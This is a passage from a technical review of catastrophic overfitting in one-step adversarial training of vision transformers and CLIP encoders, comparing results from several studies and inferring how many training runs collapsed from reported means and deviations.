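The decline is probably robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues cite Rice, Wong and Kolter's paper on that problem when they first mention the trouble with large models. Accuracy on the training images would help to confirm this, since it stays high in robust overfitting. Other researchers also use "catastrophic overfitting" loosely. *SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that transformers struggle with catastrophic overfitting, but its method targets the gap between training and test loss under multi-step adversarial training.

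The evidence for a decline is weakest in the ViT family, where robust accuracy at ε = 2 rises with size in the table and ViT-Base trails ViT-Small by only 0.4 points at ε = 4. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues give 49.3% instead of 50.1% for ViT-Base at ε = 2, which would put it just below ViT-Small. Differences this small are hard to interpret when two figures for the same setting differ by 0.8 points.

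### Runs that fell to zero

Wu and colleagues also repeated one RS-FGSM baseline three times with the same settings. Training was very unstable, and accuracy occasionally fell to zero. They don't name the model they used, and the budget was presumably ε = 2, their default. This experiment is the best evidence that a transformer can collapse when it starts from random weights. The table above has only one result per model, so it can't show how often a run fails.

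Training length may matter more here than architecture. Convolutional networks trained with RS-FGSM on ImageNet at the same perturbation budgets avoided catastrophic overfitting, but those runs lasted only 15 epochs, a twentieth as long as the transformer runs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, convolutional networks collapsed only in the longer runs.

Two changes made training steadier. The first was to remove a random share of each image's patches during training and use the whole image at test time, which works because attention accepts a sequence of any length. The second was attention dropout, which randomly sets some of the values after the attention step to zero. Dropout saves no computation, so its improvement can't come from less computation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that both methods work as regularization, making it harder for the network to fit its training data too closely.

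Both methods reduced the final robust accuracy. Random patch dropping was especially costly for small models at ε = 2:

| Patches dropped at random | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 45.0 |
| 40% | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| 60% | 21.0 | 33.2 |

One likely reason for the loss of accuracy is that random dropping weakens the training attack. If a patch is missing when the network computes the gradient, the gradient for its pixels is zero, so the FGSM step leaves them at their random starting values. The network then trains on images that are only partly attacked. The loss was smaller at ε = 4, where dropping 40% of the patches lowered ViT-Base's accuracy from 33.4% to 30.0%.

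### Dropping patches by attention

Wu and colleagues developed attention-guided adversarial training to keep the savings while losing less robustness. It removes the least influential patches after each attention step instead of removing patches before the first layer.

Each attention head produces a square matrix of weights. Each row shows how one token divides its attention among all the tokens, so its weights add up to 1. The column totals differ, and a token with a large total strongly influences the others. The method averages the matrices from all the heads in a layer, sums each column, and keeps the class token and the other tokens with the highest totals.

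The method drops vectors only after the attention step has mixed information from all of them, so the attack still gets a gradient for every patch. If each of ViT-Base's 12 layers keeps 90% of its vectors, the last layer receives 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, of the original vectors. At test time the network uses every patch.

The savings are easy to estimate. For p patches, Wu and colleagues put the cost of one ViT-Base layer at about

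$$7 \times 10^6\, p + 1.5 \times 10^3\, p^2$$

operations. With 196 patches, the first term is about 1.37 billion and the second only 0.06 billion, so the cost is almost proportional to the number of patches. Keeping 90% at each layer leaves an average of about 60% of the vectors over the 12 layers. The measured computation fell from 17.5 to 10.1 billion operations per image, and training time fell from 86 to 56 hours.

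Attention-guided dropping raised ViT-Base's accuracy against PGD-100 from 50.1% to 51.1% at ε = 2 and from 33.4% to 34.8% at ε = 4. LeViT-384 gained more than 2 points at each budget. Small models gained little or lost slightly, with ViT-Small falling from 49.4% to 48.9% at ε = 2. With attention-guided dropping, robustness increased with size throughout the ViT and LeViT families at both budgets, but CaiT-S36 remained behind CaiT-XXS36. The increase with size supports the idea that the larger models needed more regularization. These figures come from finished models, so they don't establish whether attention-guided dropping prevents robustness from falling to zero during training.

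### One-step recipes for ImageNet

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention mixes information across feature channels instead of across patches. They trained at ε = 4 for about 100 epochs, a third as many as Wu and colleagues used.

The usual recipe for training vision transformers without attacks relies on heavy data augmentation, which blends, cuts up and distorts the training images. Debenedetti and colleagues kept only basic cropping, flipping and colour changes, raised weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.05 to 0.5, and ramped up ε over the first 10 epochs. These changes increased the AutoAttack accuracy of XCiT-S12, a 26-million-parameter model, from 28.7% to 41.8%. Lighter augmentation contributed 9.4 points, higher weight decay 3.0 and the gradual increase in ε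 only 0.7.

Training with a one-step attack gave the largest model, XCiT-L12, useful robustness, but a second step helped considerably. With one step, XCiT-L12 reached 43.8% accuracy against AutoAttack, less than the 45.2% of XCiT-M12, which has fewer than half as many parameters. With two steps, XCiT-L12 reached 47.6%.

The one-step XCiT-L12 was more accurate than XCiT-M12 against PGD-10 (52.2% versus 51.5%), but less accurate against APGD-CE, the stronger attack that comes first in AutoAttack (46.1% versus 47.6%). A network can fall behind in this way if its training attack is too weak, so the decline with size may have more than one cause. But a second attack step might also have improved XCiT-M12, and without that comparison it's hard to tell how much of the gain is specific to the larger model. XCiT-L12 had not collapsed in either case.

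When Debenedetti and colleagues write that runs "collapsed", they mean that training failed outright. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, finished training with heavy augmentation at 0.08% accuracy on both unmodified and attacked images, about the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Bai and colleagues had earlier failed to train a small DeiT with heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same model with heavy augmentation to 32.7% accuracy against AutoAttack, and they suspect that their longer learning-rate warm-up, 10 epochs instead of 5, made the difference.

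This makes the three repeats by Wu and colleagues harder to interpret, because robust accuracy is zero or close to it after either kind of failure. Natural accuracy at the same epoch would distinguish the two, since catastrophic overfitting usually leaves much of it intact. The remedies give some indirect evidence. Lighter augmentation together with stronger weight decay fixed the training of ConvNeXt-T, whereas Wu and colleagues stabilized their runs by making training harder with dropped patches or dropout. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore the more plausible explanation for their runs, though far from certain.

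### Small datasets

Researchers have done less work on small datasets, partly because vision transformers train poorly on them without pretraining. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* concludes that adversarial training of these networks requires both pretraining and the SGD optimizer.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers*, also describe pretraining as critical for training vision transformers, though they found that pretraining on larger datasets did not make them much more robust. They report that adversarial training, which they tested on CIFAR-10, can make vision transformers robust. Wu and colleagues discuss that test alongside multi-step training, which they contrast with their own one-step experiments, so it is not evidence about one-step training from random weights.

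## Fine-tuning from ordinary pretrained weights

Pretraining helps a vision transformer a lot when the training attack is strong. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B and Swin-B on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs at ε = 8, with PGD-10 as the attack. They shrank the patches from 16 × 16 pixels to 4 × 4 because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32. When ViT-B started from random weights, its robust accuracy stayed near 30% even on the training images. Starting from ordinary ImageNet-1K weights improved robustness by about 20 points. Weights from ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, did no better.

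Ordinary pretrained weights have almost no adversarial robustness, so the gain presumably comes from their features, which are a useful starting point for adversarial training.

Mo and colleagues needed gradient clipping as well as pretraining to train ViT-B stably. Clipping shrinks the gradient of the weights whenever its length exceeds a limit, in this case 1. Without it, the gradients exploded at the beginning of training, and ViT-B finished with 10.00% accuracy both on unmodified images and against AutoAttack. With it, ViT-B reached 85.5% on unmodified images and 48.3% against AutoAttack. Swin-B trained well with or without clipping.

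A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores exactly 10%, and no attack can lower that score. Catastrophic overfitting instead reduces accuracy against PGD to about 0%. On CIFAR-10, unlike ImageNet, robust accuracy alone is therefore enough to distinguish the two failures.

### One-step fine-tuning of ViT-B

Salmani, Farashah and colleagues replaced the strong attack with one-step attacks in *Blacksmith*. They fine-tuned ViT-B for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, at ε = 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. They compared four existing training attacks:

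- FGSM
- RS-FGSM
- N-FGSM, which starts from random noise of up to twice the budget and does not clip the final perturbation
- PGD-2, with two steps of ε/2 each

They ran each combination with three random seeds and tested the networks against PGD-30 with three random restarts. They also trained networks with their own new method.

The preprint, which has only one version, describes "finetuning" ViT-B but doesn't name the starting weights or link to any code. The weights were almost certainly pretrained. After 30 epochs, the networks that trained successfully at ε = 8 had natural accuracies of 87% to 90%. That is slightly above the accuracy of the pretrained ViT-B of Mo and colleagues, who could not get a randomly initialized ViT-B to fit CIFAR-10 at all.

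It is less certain that the weights were ordinary. Ordinary ImageNet weights are the usual default for ViT-B, and someone who started from robust weights would be expected to say so, since it would change how to read every result. Salmani and colleagues cite Mo and colleagues as evidence that multi-step training works on vision transformers, but they don't say they followed the same recipe. They cite Wu and colleagues for their learning-rate schedule, which lowers the rate in steps, but Wu and colleagues used a smooth cosine decay. The schedule of Mo and colleagues, which divides the rate by 10 at epochs 36 and 38, fits the description better. The rest of this section treats the weights as ordinary, which is an inference.

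At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, the results as means and standard deviations over three seeds were:

| Training attack | Natural accuracy (%) | Accuracy against PGD-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.37 ± 15.51 | 9.93 ± 14.05 |
| RS-FGSM | 88.7 ± 0.62 | 43.23 ± 0.93 |
| N-FGSM | 67.93 ± 23.83 | 31.4 ± 22.2 |
| PGD-2 | 89.99 ± 0.08 | 43.51 ± 0.13 |

The one-step methods use the step schedule here, and PGD-2 uses a cyclic one, in which the learning rate rises and then falls. Salmani and colleagues chose the better schedule for each method. When they trained RS-FGSM with the cyclic schedule instead, it collapsed in all three runs at ε = 8.

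### How many runs collapsed

The mean of 9.93% and standard deviation of 14.05 combine runs that collapsed with runs that didn't, so the mean doesn't represent a typical run. One can calculate how many runs were in each group from these two figures.

Suppose that one run of three keeps a robust accuracy of s and the other two fall to zero. The mean is s/3. The surviving run is 2s/3 away from the mean and the collapsed runs are s/3 away, so the population standard deviation, which averages the squared distances over all three runs, is

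$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\left(\tfrac{2s}{3}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{s}{3}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{3}\,s$$

The ratio of the deviation to the mean is √2, or about 1.414, for any s. If two runs keep s and one falls to zero, the deviation is the same but the mean is 2s/3, so the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

Over three runs, FGSM has a mean accuracy of 9.93% with a standard deviation of 14.05%. The ratio of the deviation to the mean is 1.415, so one run survived with an accuracy of about 29.8% and two collapsed to about 0%. N-FGSM has a mean of 31.4% and a standard deviation of 22.2%, a ratio of 0.707, so two runs survived with about 47.1% and one collapsed. The deviations for RS-FGSM and PGD-2 are far too small for any of their runs to have collapsed.

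The calculation depends on which standard deviation formula Salmani and colleagues used. Many statistics programs compute the sample deviation, which for three runs divides by 2 instead of 3 and would make the ratio of deviation to mean 1.732 for one survivor and 0.866 for two. Their tables are fairly strong evidence that they used the population formula, which divides by 3. Under that formula, one survivor gives a ratio of √2, the largest that three non-negative numbers can have. A ratio of 1.41 or 1.42 occurs three times in the step-schedule results and nine times in the cyclic ones, and the only higher ratios belong to means below 0.2%, where rounding dominates.

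*ZeroGrad* (2021), which shares a co-author with *Blacksmith*, reports a similar result. Three runs of RS-FGSM with gradient clipping on CIFAR-10 averaged 31.11% accuracy against PGD-50, with a standard deviation of 22.00, and the best run reached 48.51%. The ratio of the deviation to the mean is again 0.707, as expected if one of the three runs collapsed. Gradient clipping therefore does not reliably prevent collapse, at least at that clipping value, though tighter clipping stabilized the runs.

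The same test gives the number of collapsed runs, out of three, at every budget:

| Data | Training attack | ε = 8 | ε = 10 | ε = 12 | ε = 14 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | RS-FGSM | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
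| CIFAR-100 | N-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are calculated from the published means and deviations. In five cells the ratio is not close to either 1.414 or 0.707, which happens when the surviving runs differ from each other or a failed run stays slightly above zero. The most likely count is still clear in four of these cells. In the fifth, FGSM at ε = 14 on CIFAR-10, either one run fell to zero or two fell to about 5%.

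Altogether, 41 or 42 of the 90 one-step runs collapsed, compared with 1 of the 30 PGD-2 runs. The PGD-2 collapse was at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, where the three runs had a mean of 15.86% and a standard deviation of 11.17, which fits two runs near 23.8% and one at about 0.1%.

### What the counts mean

On CIFAR-10, the pretrained transformer collapsed at about the same budgets as a convolutional network trained from random weights for the same number of epochs. Like the networks of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, ViT-B collapsed at ε = 8 with FGSM, and at ε = 10 but not ε = 8 with RS-FGSM. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues introduced N-FGSM and reported, from a large set of experiments, that it does not suffer from catastrophic overfitting, but it collapsed in 7 of the 30 ViT-B runs.

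Three seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a method collapses. A method that collapses in half of its runs would still avoid collapse in all three one time in eight, so RS-FGSM at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 may be less reliable than it looks. The small number of seeds may also explain why collapse did not become steadily more common as the budget grew. The study includes no budgets below ε = 8, so it gives no information about ε = 4, the usual budget on ImageNet.

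RS-FGSM collapsed far more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 with the same network, attack and number of epochs. This supports the idea that the threshold depends on the data. Salmani and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-100 being harder.

Training can go badly even when no runs are counted as collapsed. At ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, FGSM left all three networks above 13% against PGD-30, but their average natural accuracy was only 33.1%. N-FGSM did little better, with 37.0%, while PGD-2 averaged 64.6% even with its collapsed run included. The one FGSM network that survived at ε = 8 also had poor natural accuracy, at most 61.3% given the three networks' mean of 39.37% and standard deviation of 15.51. It may have collapsed and partly recovered, as a convolutional network did in experiments by Kim and colleagues, or it may have trained badly without collapsing.

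The collapsed transformers often lost much of their natural accuracy, unlike the convolutional networks that kept about 85% on CIFAR-10. Based on the mean and deviation for N-FGSM at ε = 8, the collapsed run's natural accuracy was between about 34% and 43%, since a higher value would require one of the other two runs to exceed 100%. On CIFAR-100, the outcome depended on the attack. All three RS-FGSM runs at ε = 16 had 0.0% accuracy against PGD-30, but their natural accuracy averaged 63.3%, higher than the 55.8% for PGD-2. This resembles collapse in convolutional networks. All three FGSM runs at ε = 16 also had 0.0% accuracy against PGD-30, but kept only 15.9% natural accuracy.

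Exploding gradients like those Mo and colleagues saw can't explain these zeros on their own, since a network that gives every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. General instability may still have contributed. Salmani and colleagues don't mention gradient clipping, and they report that their own method is likely to diverge unless the early layers first gain some robustness. They also don't report accuracy against FGSM, which has to stay high for a failure to count as catastrophic overfitting. Without that figure, the RS-FGSM runs on CIFAR-100 are the clearest cases, and the runs with low natural accuracy could be a mixture of collapse and failed training.

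Zhao and Bagchi started from robust weights and found that full fine-tuning with plain FGSM was very stable at ε = 8 but overfit at ε = 16. They also used different datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

### Mixing one-step and two-step training

Salmani and colleagues aimed to match the reliability of PGD-2 using only as much compute as FGSM. Their method, Blacksmith, randomly chooses between two kinds of training for each batch of images.

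*Hammering* is ordinary one-step training, which attacks the batch through all 12 layers and updates all the weights. For this attack, the basic version of Blacksmith uses FGSM with a step of ε, and Blacksmith (RS) uses RS-FGSM with a step of 1.25ε.

*Forging* uses a two-step attack on the first half of the network:

1. Pass the images through the first seven layers and send the result directly to the classification head, skipping the last five.
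2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels through this shortened network and take a step of half the usual size.
3. Repeat both operations once from the new point.
4. Train the patch embedding and the first six layers on the resulting images, and leave the other six layers unchanged.

Forging trains only the first six layers, but the attack uses seven because the head takes only the class token as input. If the attack stopped after layer 6, that layer's changes to the other tokens would not affect the loss. In layer 7 the class token gathers information from all the tokens, so every weight in the first six layers can affect the loss. Layer 7's output can go straight to the head because each layer of a vision transformer produces vectors of the same size as its input. Most convolutional networks change the size along the way.

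The probability of forging is 0.66 in the first 15 epochs and 0.33 in the last 15. Each kind of training has its own optimizer so that the momentum of one does not affect the other. Both learning rates peak at 0.2.

The researchers concentrated on the early layers because they expected that later layers could not easily correct a perturbation that the early ones passed on. When N-FGSM collapsed in one of their runs, the last six layers also began to amplify perturbations much more. They acknowledge that collapse has no agreed explanation and say they aimed only to make training behave more like PGD.

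No Blacksmith run collapsed. The deviations over three seeds were at most 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and Blacksmith (RS) had the highest average in every one of the ten main comparisons:

| Data and budget | Blacksmith | Blacksmith (RS) | PGD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 42.09 | 44.47 | 43.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | 29.53 | 32.11 | 30.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | 22.04 | 24.17 | 15.86 |
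| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 22.29 | 24.58 | 23.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 16 | 11.21 | 12.52 | 11.66 |

These are accuracies against PGD-30, in percent. Blacksmith (RS) was more robust than PGD-2 but had lower natural accuracy. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, its natural accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 90.0% for PGD-2. The large gap in robustness at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from one PGD-2 run that collapsed. The other two PGD-2 runs were about as robust as Blacksmith (RS).

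The comparison with N-FGSM needs the same correction. Salmani and colleagues say that Blacksmith is up to 1.5 times as accurate, but their averages for N-FGSM include collapsed runs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the two N-FGSM networks that did not collapse had about 47.1% accuracy, compared with 44.47% for Blacksmith (RS). At ε = 10, the figures were about 39.4% and 37.42%. Blacksmith's advantage at these budgets is reliability. At ε = 12 and above, Blacksmith was more accurate even though no N-FGSM run collapsed.

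Salmani and colleagues tested the basic version with AutoAttack to check that its robustness was real. It scored 40.50% at ε = 8 and 16.75% at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, and 21.03% and 8.25% on CIFAR-100. These scores are 1 to 2 points below the PGD-30 results at ε = 8 and 3 to 5 points below them at ε = 16, so PGD-30 overstates robustness at the larger budget, but the basic version had not collapsed. They left out the other methods because, they said, those had collapsed, although RS-FGSM and PGD-2 were both stable at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. The study therefore doesn't show which method is most robust to AutoAttack.

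Training on CIFAR-10 took 14,137 seconds with Blacksmith, 14,315 with FGSM, 19,921 with PGD-2 and 63,649 with PGD-10. Blacksmith took 29% less time than PGD-2, a modest saving of about 1.6 hours. The times for FGSM and PGD fit a constant time per attack step plus a fixed time for weight updates. The eight extra steps of PGD-10 over PGD-2 add 5,466 seconds each, which leaves 8,989 seconds for the weight updates and predicts 14,455 seconds for FGSM, within 1% of the measurement. Blacksmith takes about as long as FGSM because its two attack steps go through only 7 of the 12 layers and it updates only half of the network.

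It isn't clear which part of the method prevents collapse. Salmani and colleagues did not try mixing FGSM with ordinary PGD-2 through all 12 layers, or forging the last six layers instead of the first six. They varied only how often forging happens, at ε = 16. On CIFAR-100, raising the constant forging probability from 0.33 to 0.5 increased robust accuracy from 6.66% to 11.09%. On CIFAR-10, the same change altered it by less than a percentage point. The two-step attack is probably the main reason the method avoids collapse, since PGD-2 alone collapsed in only one of 30 runs.

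### Model size

N-FGSM worked much better on ViT-Small, which has about a quarter as many parameters as ViT-B. Salmani and colleagues fine-tuned it at two budgets, again with three seeds, and N-FGSM gave the best robust accuracy in all four settings. The table shows accuracy against PGD-30:

| Data and budget | ViT-Small, N-FGSM | ViT-B, N-FGSM | ViT-Small, PGD-2 | ViT-B, PGD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
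| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 45.76 | 31.4 (1 collapsed) | 41.74 | 43.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | 25.31 | 21.28 | 23.61 | 15.86 (1 collapsed) |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 23.85 | 15.64 (1 collapsed) | 19.9 | 23.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 16 | 13.58 | 11.69 | 11.35 | 11.66 |

The deviations for ViT-Small were all below 0.6 points, so none of its runs collapsed. But N-FGSM had the lowest natural accuracy of the methods Salmani and colleagues compared. At ε = 16 on CIFAR-10 it reached 49.6%, while PGD-2 reached 69.9%. They attribute this to the large random noise. They expect Blacksmith's advantage over N-FGSM to grow with model size, but they tested only two sizes.

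The evidence that ViT-B is more prone to collapse than ViT-Small is suggestive at best. With N-FGSM and PGD-2 together, 3 of the 24 ViT-B runs in these settings collapsed and none of the 24 ViT-Small runs did. If size made no difference, all three collapses would still be in ViT-B runs about 12% of the time. ViT-B also did worse in a comparison that doesn't rely on collapse. At ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM gave it 4 points less robust accuracy and 12.6 points less natural accuracy than ViT-Small. The study contains no results for FGSM or RS-FGSM on ViT-Small.

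Larger models do no worse than smaller ones when the training attack is strong. With PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues measured 49.1% accuracy against AutoAttack for ViT-B and 46.4% for ViT-Small. The table shows the same pattern for PGD-2 at ε = 8. Size seems to hurt only when the attack is weak, perhaps because a larger network has more ways to shape its loss so that weak attacks fail. Wu and colleagues saw a milder decline with size in transformers they trained from random weights with RS-FGSM.

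*SORA* (2026) also found little sign of catastrophic overfitting in ViT-Small. It trained the model with one-step methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of tissue images, and tracked PertAlign, a measure that is close to 1 when the loss has little distortion. PertAlign stayed close to 1 for ViT-Small but fell to about 0.7 in some ResNets. The paper takes this as agreeing with earlier findings that vision transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting. It tested only the Small version, so the conclusion may not extend to ViT-B, which collapsed in the experiments of Salmani and colleagues.

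### CLIP image encoders

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can do this for classes it was not trained to recognize, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Most large models that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder, so its weakness to adversarial examples affects them too.

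*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes several recipes that fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images and differ mainly in what the attack maximizes. TeCoA, the first, uses the match between an image and its caption both to create the attack and to train the encoder. FARE needs no labels and creates its attack by pushing an image's vector as far as possible from its original position. The attack is usually PGD with several steps, which Zhang and colleagues also build on.

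*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) also uses PGD from a random start with a fixed number of steps. Results from multi-step training can't show whether a CLIP encoder would collapse under FGSM. The ViT-B results above are the nearest available evidence, but they come from a different kind of pretraining.

Wang and colleagues use "catastrophic overfitting" differently, to mean drift from the pretrained weights and robust overfitting. When they fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet, the distance between the new and original weights grew throughout training, and it grew faster with attacked images than with unmodified ones. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet but reduced it on other datasets.

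Their remedy adds two terms to the training loss. One keeps the model's output on attacked images close to the original CLIP's output on the same images, and the other keeps the model's outputs on attacked and unmodified images close to each other. Compared with the best earlier method, this raised average robust accuracy on 15 other datasets by 4.99 points and natural accuracy by 8.72. Limiting drift this way might also slow a collapse in one-step training, but their experiments test only drift.

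Zhang and colleagues found a different weakness in the attack. They used PGD to lower the similarity between images from six animal classes and a simple caption, and it succeeded every time. When they measured similarity to richer descriptions of each class, the attack had lowered it for 64.8% of the images by one measure and only 28.6% by another. Some attacked images matched their class better than the originals did.

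This resembles the abnormal adversarial examples that Lin and colleagues counted during collapse, but here PGD works as intended, and the cause is a caption that captures only part of the class, not a curved loss. Averaging over many descriptions when creating the attack improved zero-shot robust accuracy by at least 3.85 points over earlier methods. An attack's failure under one of these richer measures is therefore not evidence of collapse in a CLIP encoder.

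## Fine-tuning from robustly pretrained weights

*Blacksmith* reports six ViT-B runs with plain FGSM at ε = 8, probably started from ordinary weights, and three of them collapsed. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned ViT-B and Swin-B with plain FGSM from robustly pretrained weights. They report no collapse at ε = 4 or ε = 8, and in their sweep of budgets collapse began at ε = 12. They conclude that FGSM is much more stable in fine-tuning than in training from random weights. Their experiments differ from those in *Blacksmith* in several other ways, so the robust weights are only one possible reason for the stability.

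### How the comparison worked

Zhao and Bagchi took both networks from ARES 2.0, a public library of robust models. They fine-tuned them on Caltech256, Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), Oxford Flowers102 (only 2,040 training images), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They resized all images to 224 × 224 pixels to match the pretraining, which enlarged the CIFAR images sevenfold in each dimension.

For each network and dataset, they trained once with plain FGSM and once with PGD-7, using steps of ε/4. Training lasted 40 epochs on Caltech256 and Dogs and 20 on the other three datasets. They used SGD with a default learning rate of 0.05, which they tuned for each setting to make training converge. The rate dropped tenfold a quarter of the way through training and again at three quarters. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-10 and reported the best value from each run, so a run that collapsed late could still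 have a good score.

### Raising the budget on Caltech256

The sweep used full fine-tuning of Swin-B on Caltech256. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column is PGD-7's robust accuracy minus FGSM's.

| ε | PGD-7, natural | PGD-7, robust | FGSM, natural | FGSM, robust | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.0 | 72.2 | 83.3 | 72.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 64.5 | 82.1 | 63.6 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 76.3 | 50.4 | 77.9 | 50.1 | 0.3 |
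| 12 | 71.6 | 40.9 | 74.0 | 37.7 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 66.4 | 34.5 | 60.1 | 24.5 | 10.0 |
| 24 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 9.1 | −6.2 |

Up to ε = 8, one-step training works about as well as seven-step training. At ε = 12, the FGSM run collapsed during training, and the 37.7% is its best accuracy, not its final accuracy. Zhao and Bagchi tested no budgets between 8 and 12, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. At ε = 16, the best FGSM network was also less accurate on unmodified images, perhaps because robustness peaked before the network had learned the new task well.

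The failure at ε = 24 is different because neither network learned the task. The PGD-7 network had exactly the same accuracy with and without an attack, as it would if it gave every image the same label, and the FGSM network did slightly better. Multi-step training failed too, so this row contains no information about catastrophic overfitting.

### Five datasets at the usual budgets

Zhao and Bagchi summarize their results as averages over the five datasets. At ε = 4, FGSM was 0.39 points less robust than PGD-7 on Swin-B. At ε = 8, it was 1.39 points less robust on Swin-B and 1.85 on ViT-B. These averages also cover three methods that train only some of the parameters. For full fine-tuning alone, the robust accuracies at ε = 8 were:

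| Dataset | Swin-B, PGD-7 | Swin-B, FGSM | ViT-B, PGD-7 | ViT-B, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 50.24 | 50.13 | 46.15 | 45.07 |
| Dogs | 24.48 | 23.82 | 20.85 | 18.47 |
| Flowers | 48.43 | 47.37 | 49.83 | 49.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.08 | 57.60 | 59.42 | 57.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.17 | 35.74 | 35.67 | 33.84 |

In this table, full fine-tuning with FGSM lost an average of 0.95 points on Swin-B and 1.66 on ViT-B, somewhat less than the published averages. At ε = 4, it lost 0.05 points on Swin-B, the only model for which Zhao and Bagchi give results at that setting. The PGD-7 figure for Swin-B on Caltech256 is 50.24 here and 50.42 in their sweep, probably because two digits were swapped. With either figure, the gap between PGD-7 and FGSM is under half a point.

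FGSM gave lower robust accuracy in all ten comparisons at ε = 8, with the largest gap, 2.48 points, for Swin-B on CIFAR-10. It also gave higher natural accuracy in nine of the ten, by about one point on average. A slightly weaker training attack would produce both effects. None of the ten robust accuracies is near zero, which is where a collapse early in training would have left them.

To check that PGD-10 had not overstated robustness, Zhao and Bagchi ran AutoAttack on 1,000 random test images each from Dogs and Flowers. They don't name the network, but it was presumably Swin-B, the only one with results at ε = 4. With full fine-tuning, the FGSM network was slightly ahead in all four cases:

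| Dataset and budget | PGD-7 | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, ε = 4 | 32.4 | 33.3 |
| Dogs, ε = 8 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| Flowers, ε = 4 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| Flowers, ε = 8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these differences are too small to rank the two methods. But they make an undetected collapse very unlikely. If FGSM training had produced a network that resisted PGD-10 but not stronger attacks, AutoAttack would have reduced its accuracy much more than that of the PGD-7 network. At ε = 8, AutoAttack reduced the FGSM network's accuracy by 3.0 points on Dogs and 3.7 on Flowers, and the PGD-7 network's by 4.3 and 5.3. Zhao and Bagchi did not run AutoAttack on the CIFAR networks, the ones comparable with *Blacksmith*.

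### The missing controls

To show that FGSM does collapse without pretraining, Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on Caltech256 at ε = 8. The network stayed robust when trained with PGD-7 but ended with almost no robustness to PGD-10 when trained with FGSM. They used a convolutional network because training a transformer from random weights took too much compute. When they tried it on CIFAR-10, training accuracy was only about 26% after 40 epochs.

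This control changes the architecture as well as the starting weights, so the collapse could be due to either. Transformers don't always collapse when they start from random weights. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that plain FGSM trains vision transformers effectively without catastrophic overfitting. The results for ViT-Small in *SORA* are mixed. That network seems to have started from random weights, given its natural accuracy of only 38.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM-trained network had 25.4% accuracy against both FGSM and PGD-10. On another dataset, apparently the tissue images, it had 82.4% against FGSM but 8.2% against PGD-10, a clear collapse. A randomly initialized Swin-B might therefore have avoided collapse on Caltech256, in which case the stability there could not be attributed to pretraining.

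Zhao and Bagchi also have no run that starts from ordinary pretrained weights, so their results can't separate the effect of the robust weights from the effects of pretraining in general and the rest of the training recipe.

Learning-rate tuning may also have hidden collapses. Wong and colleagues observed that some learning-rate schedules or numbers of epochs can make FGSM training more likely to collapse. Zhao and Bagchi tuned the rate for each setting but don't list the values they tried or chose. If a run collapsed and they switched to another rate, they would have reported only the stable run. Their results therefore show only that FGSM is stable at ε = 8 for some learning rate, and it may collapse at others.

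### Differences from the runs that collapsed

The closest comparison between the two studies is full fine-tuning of ViT-B with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

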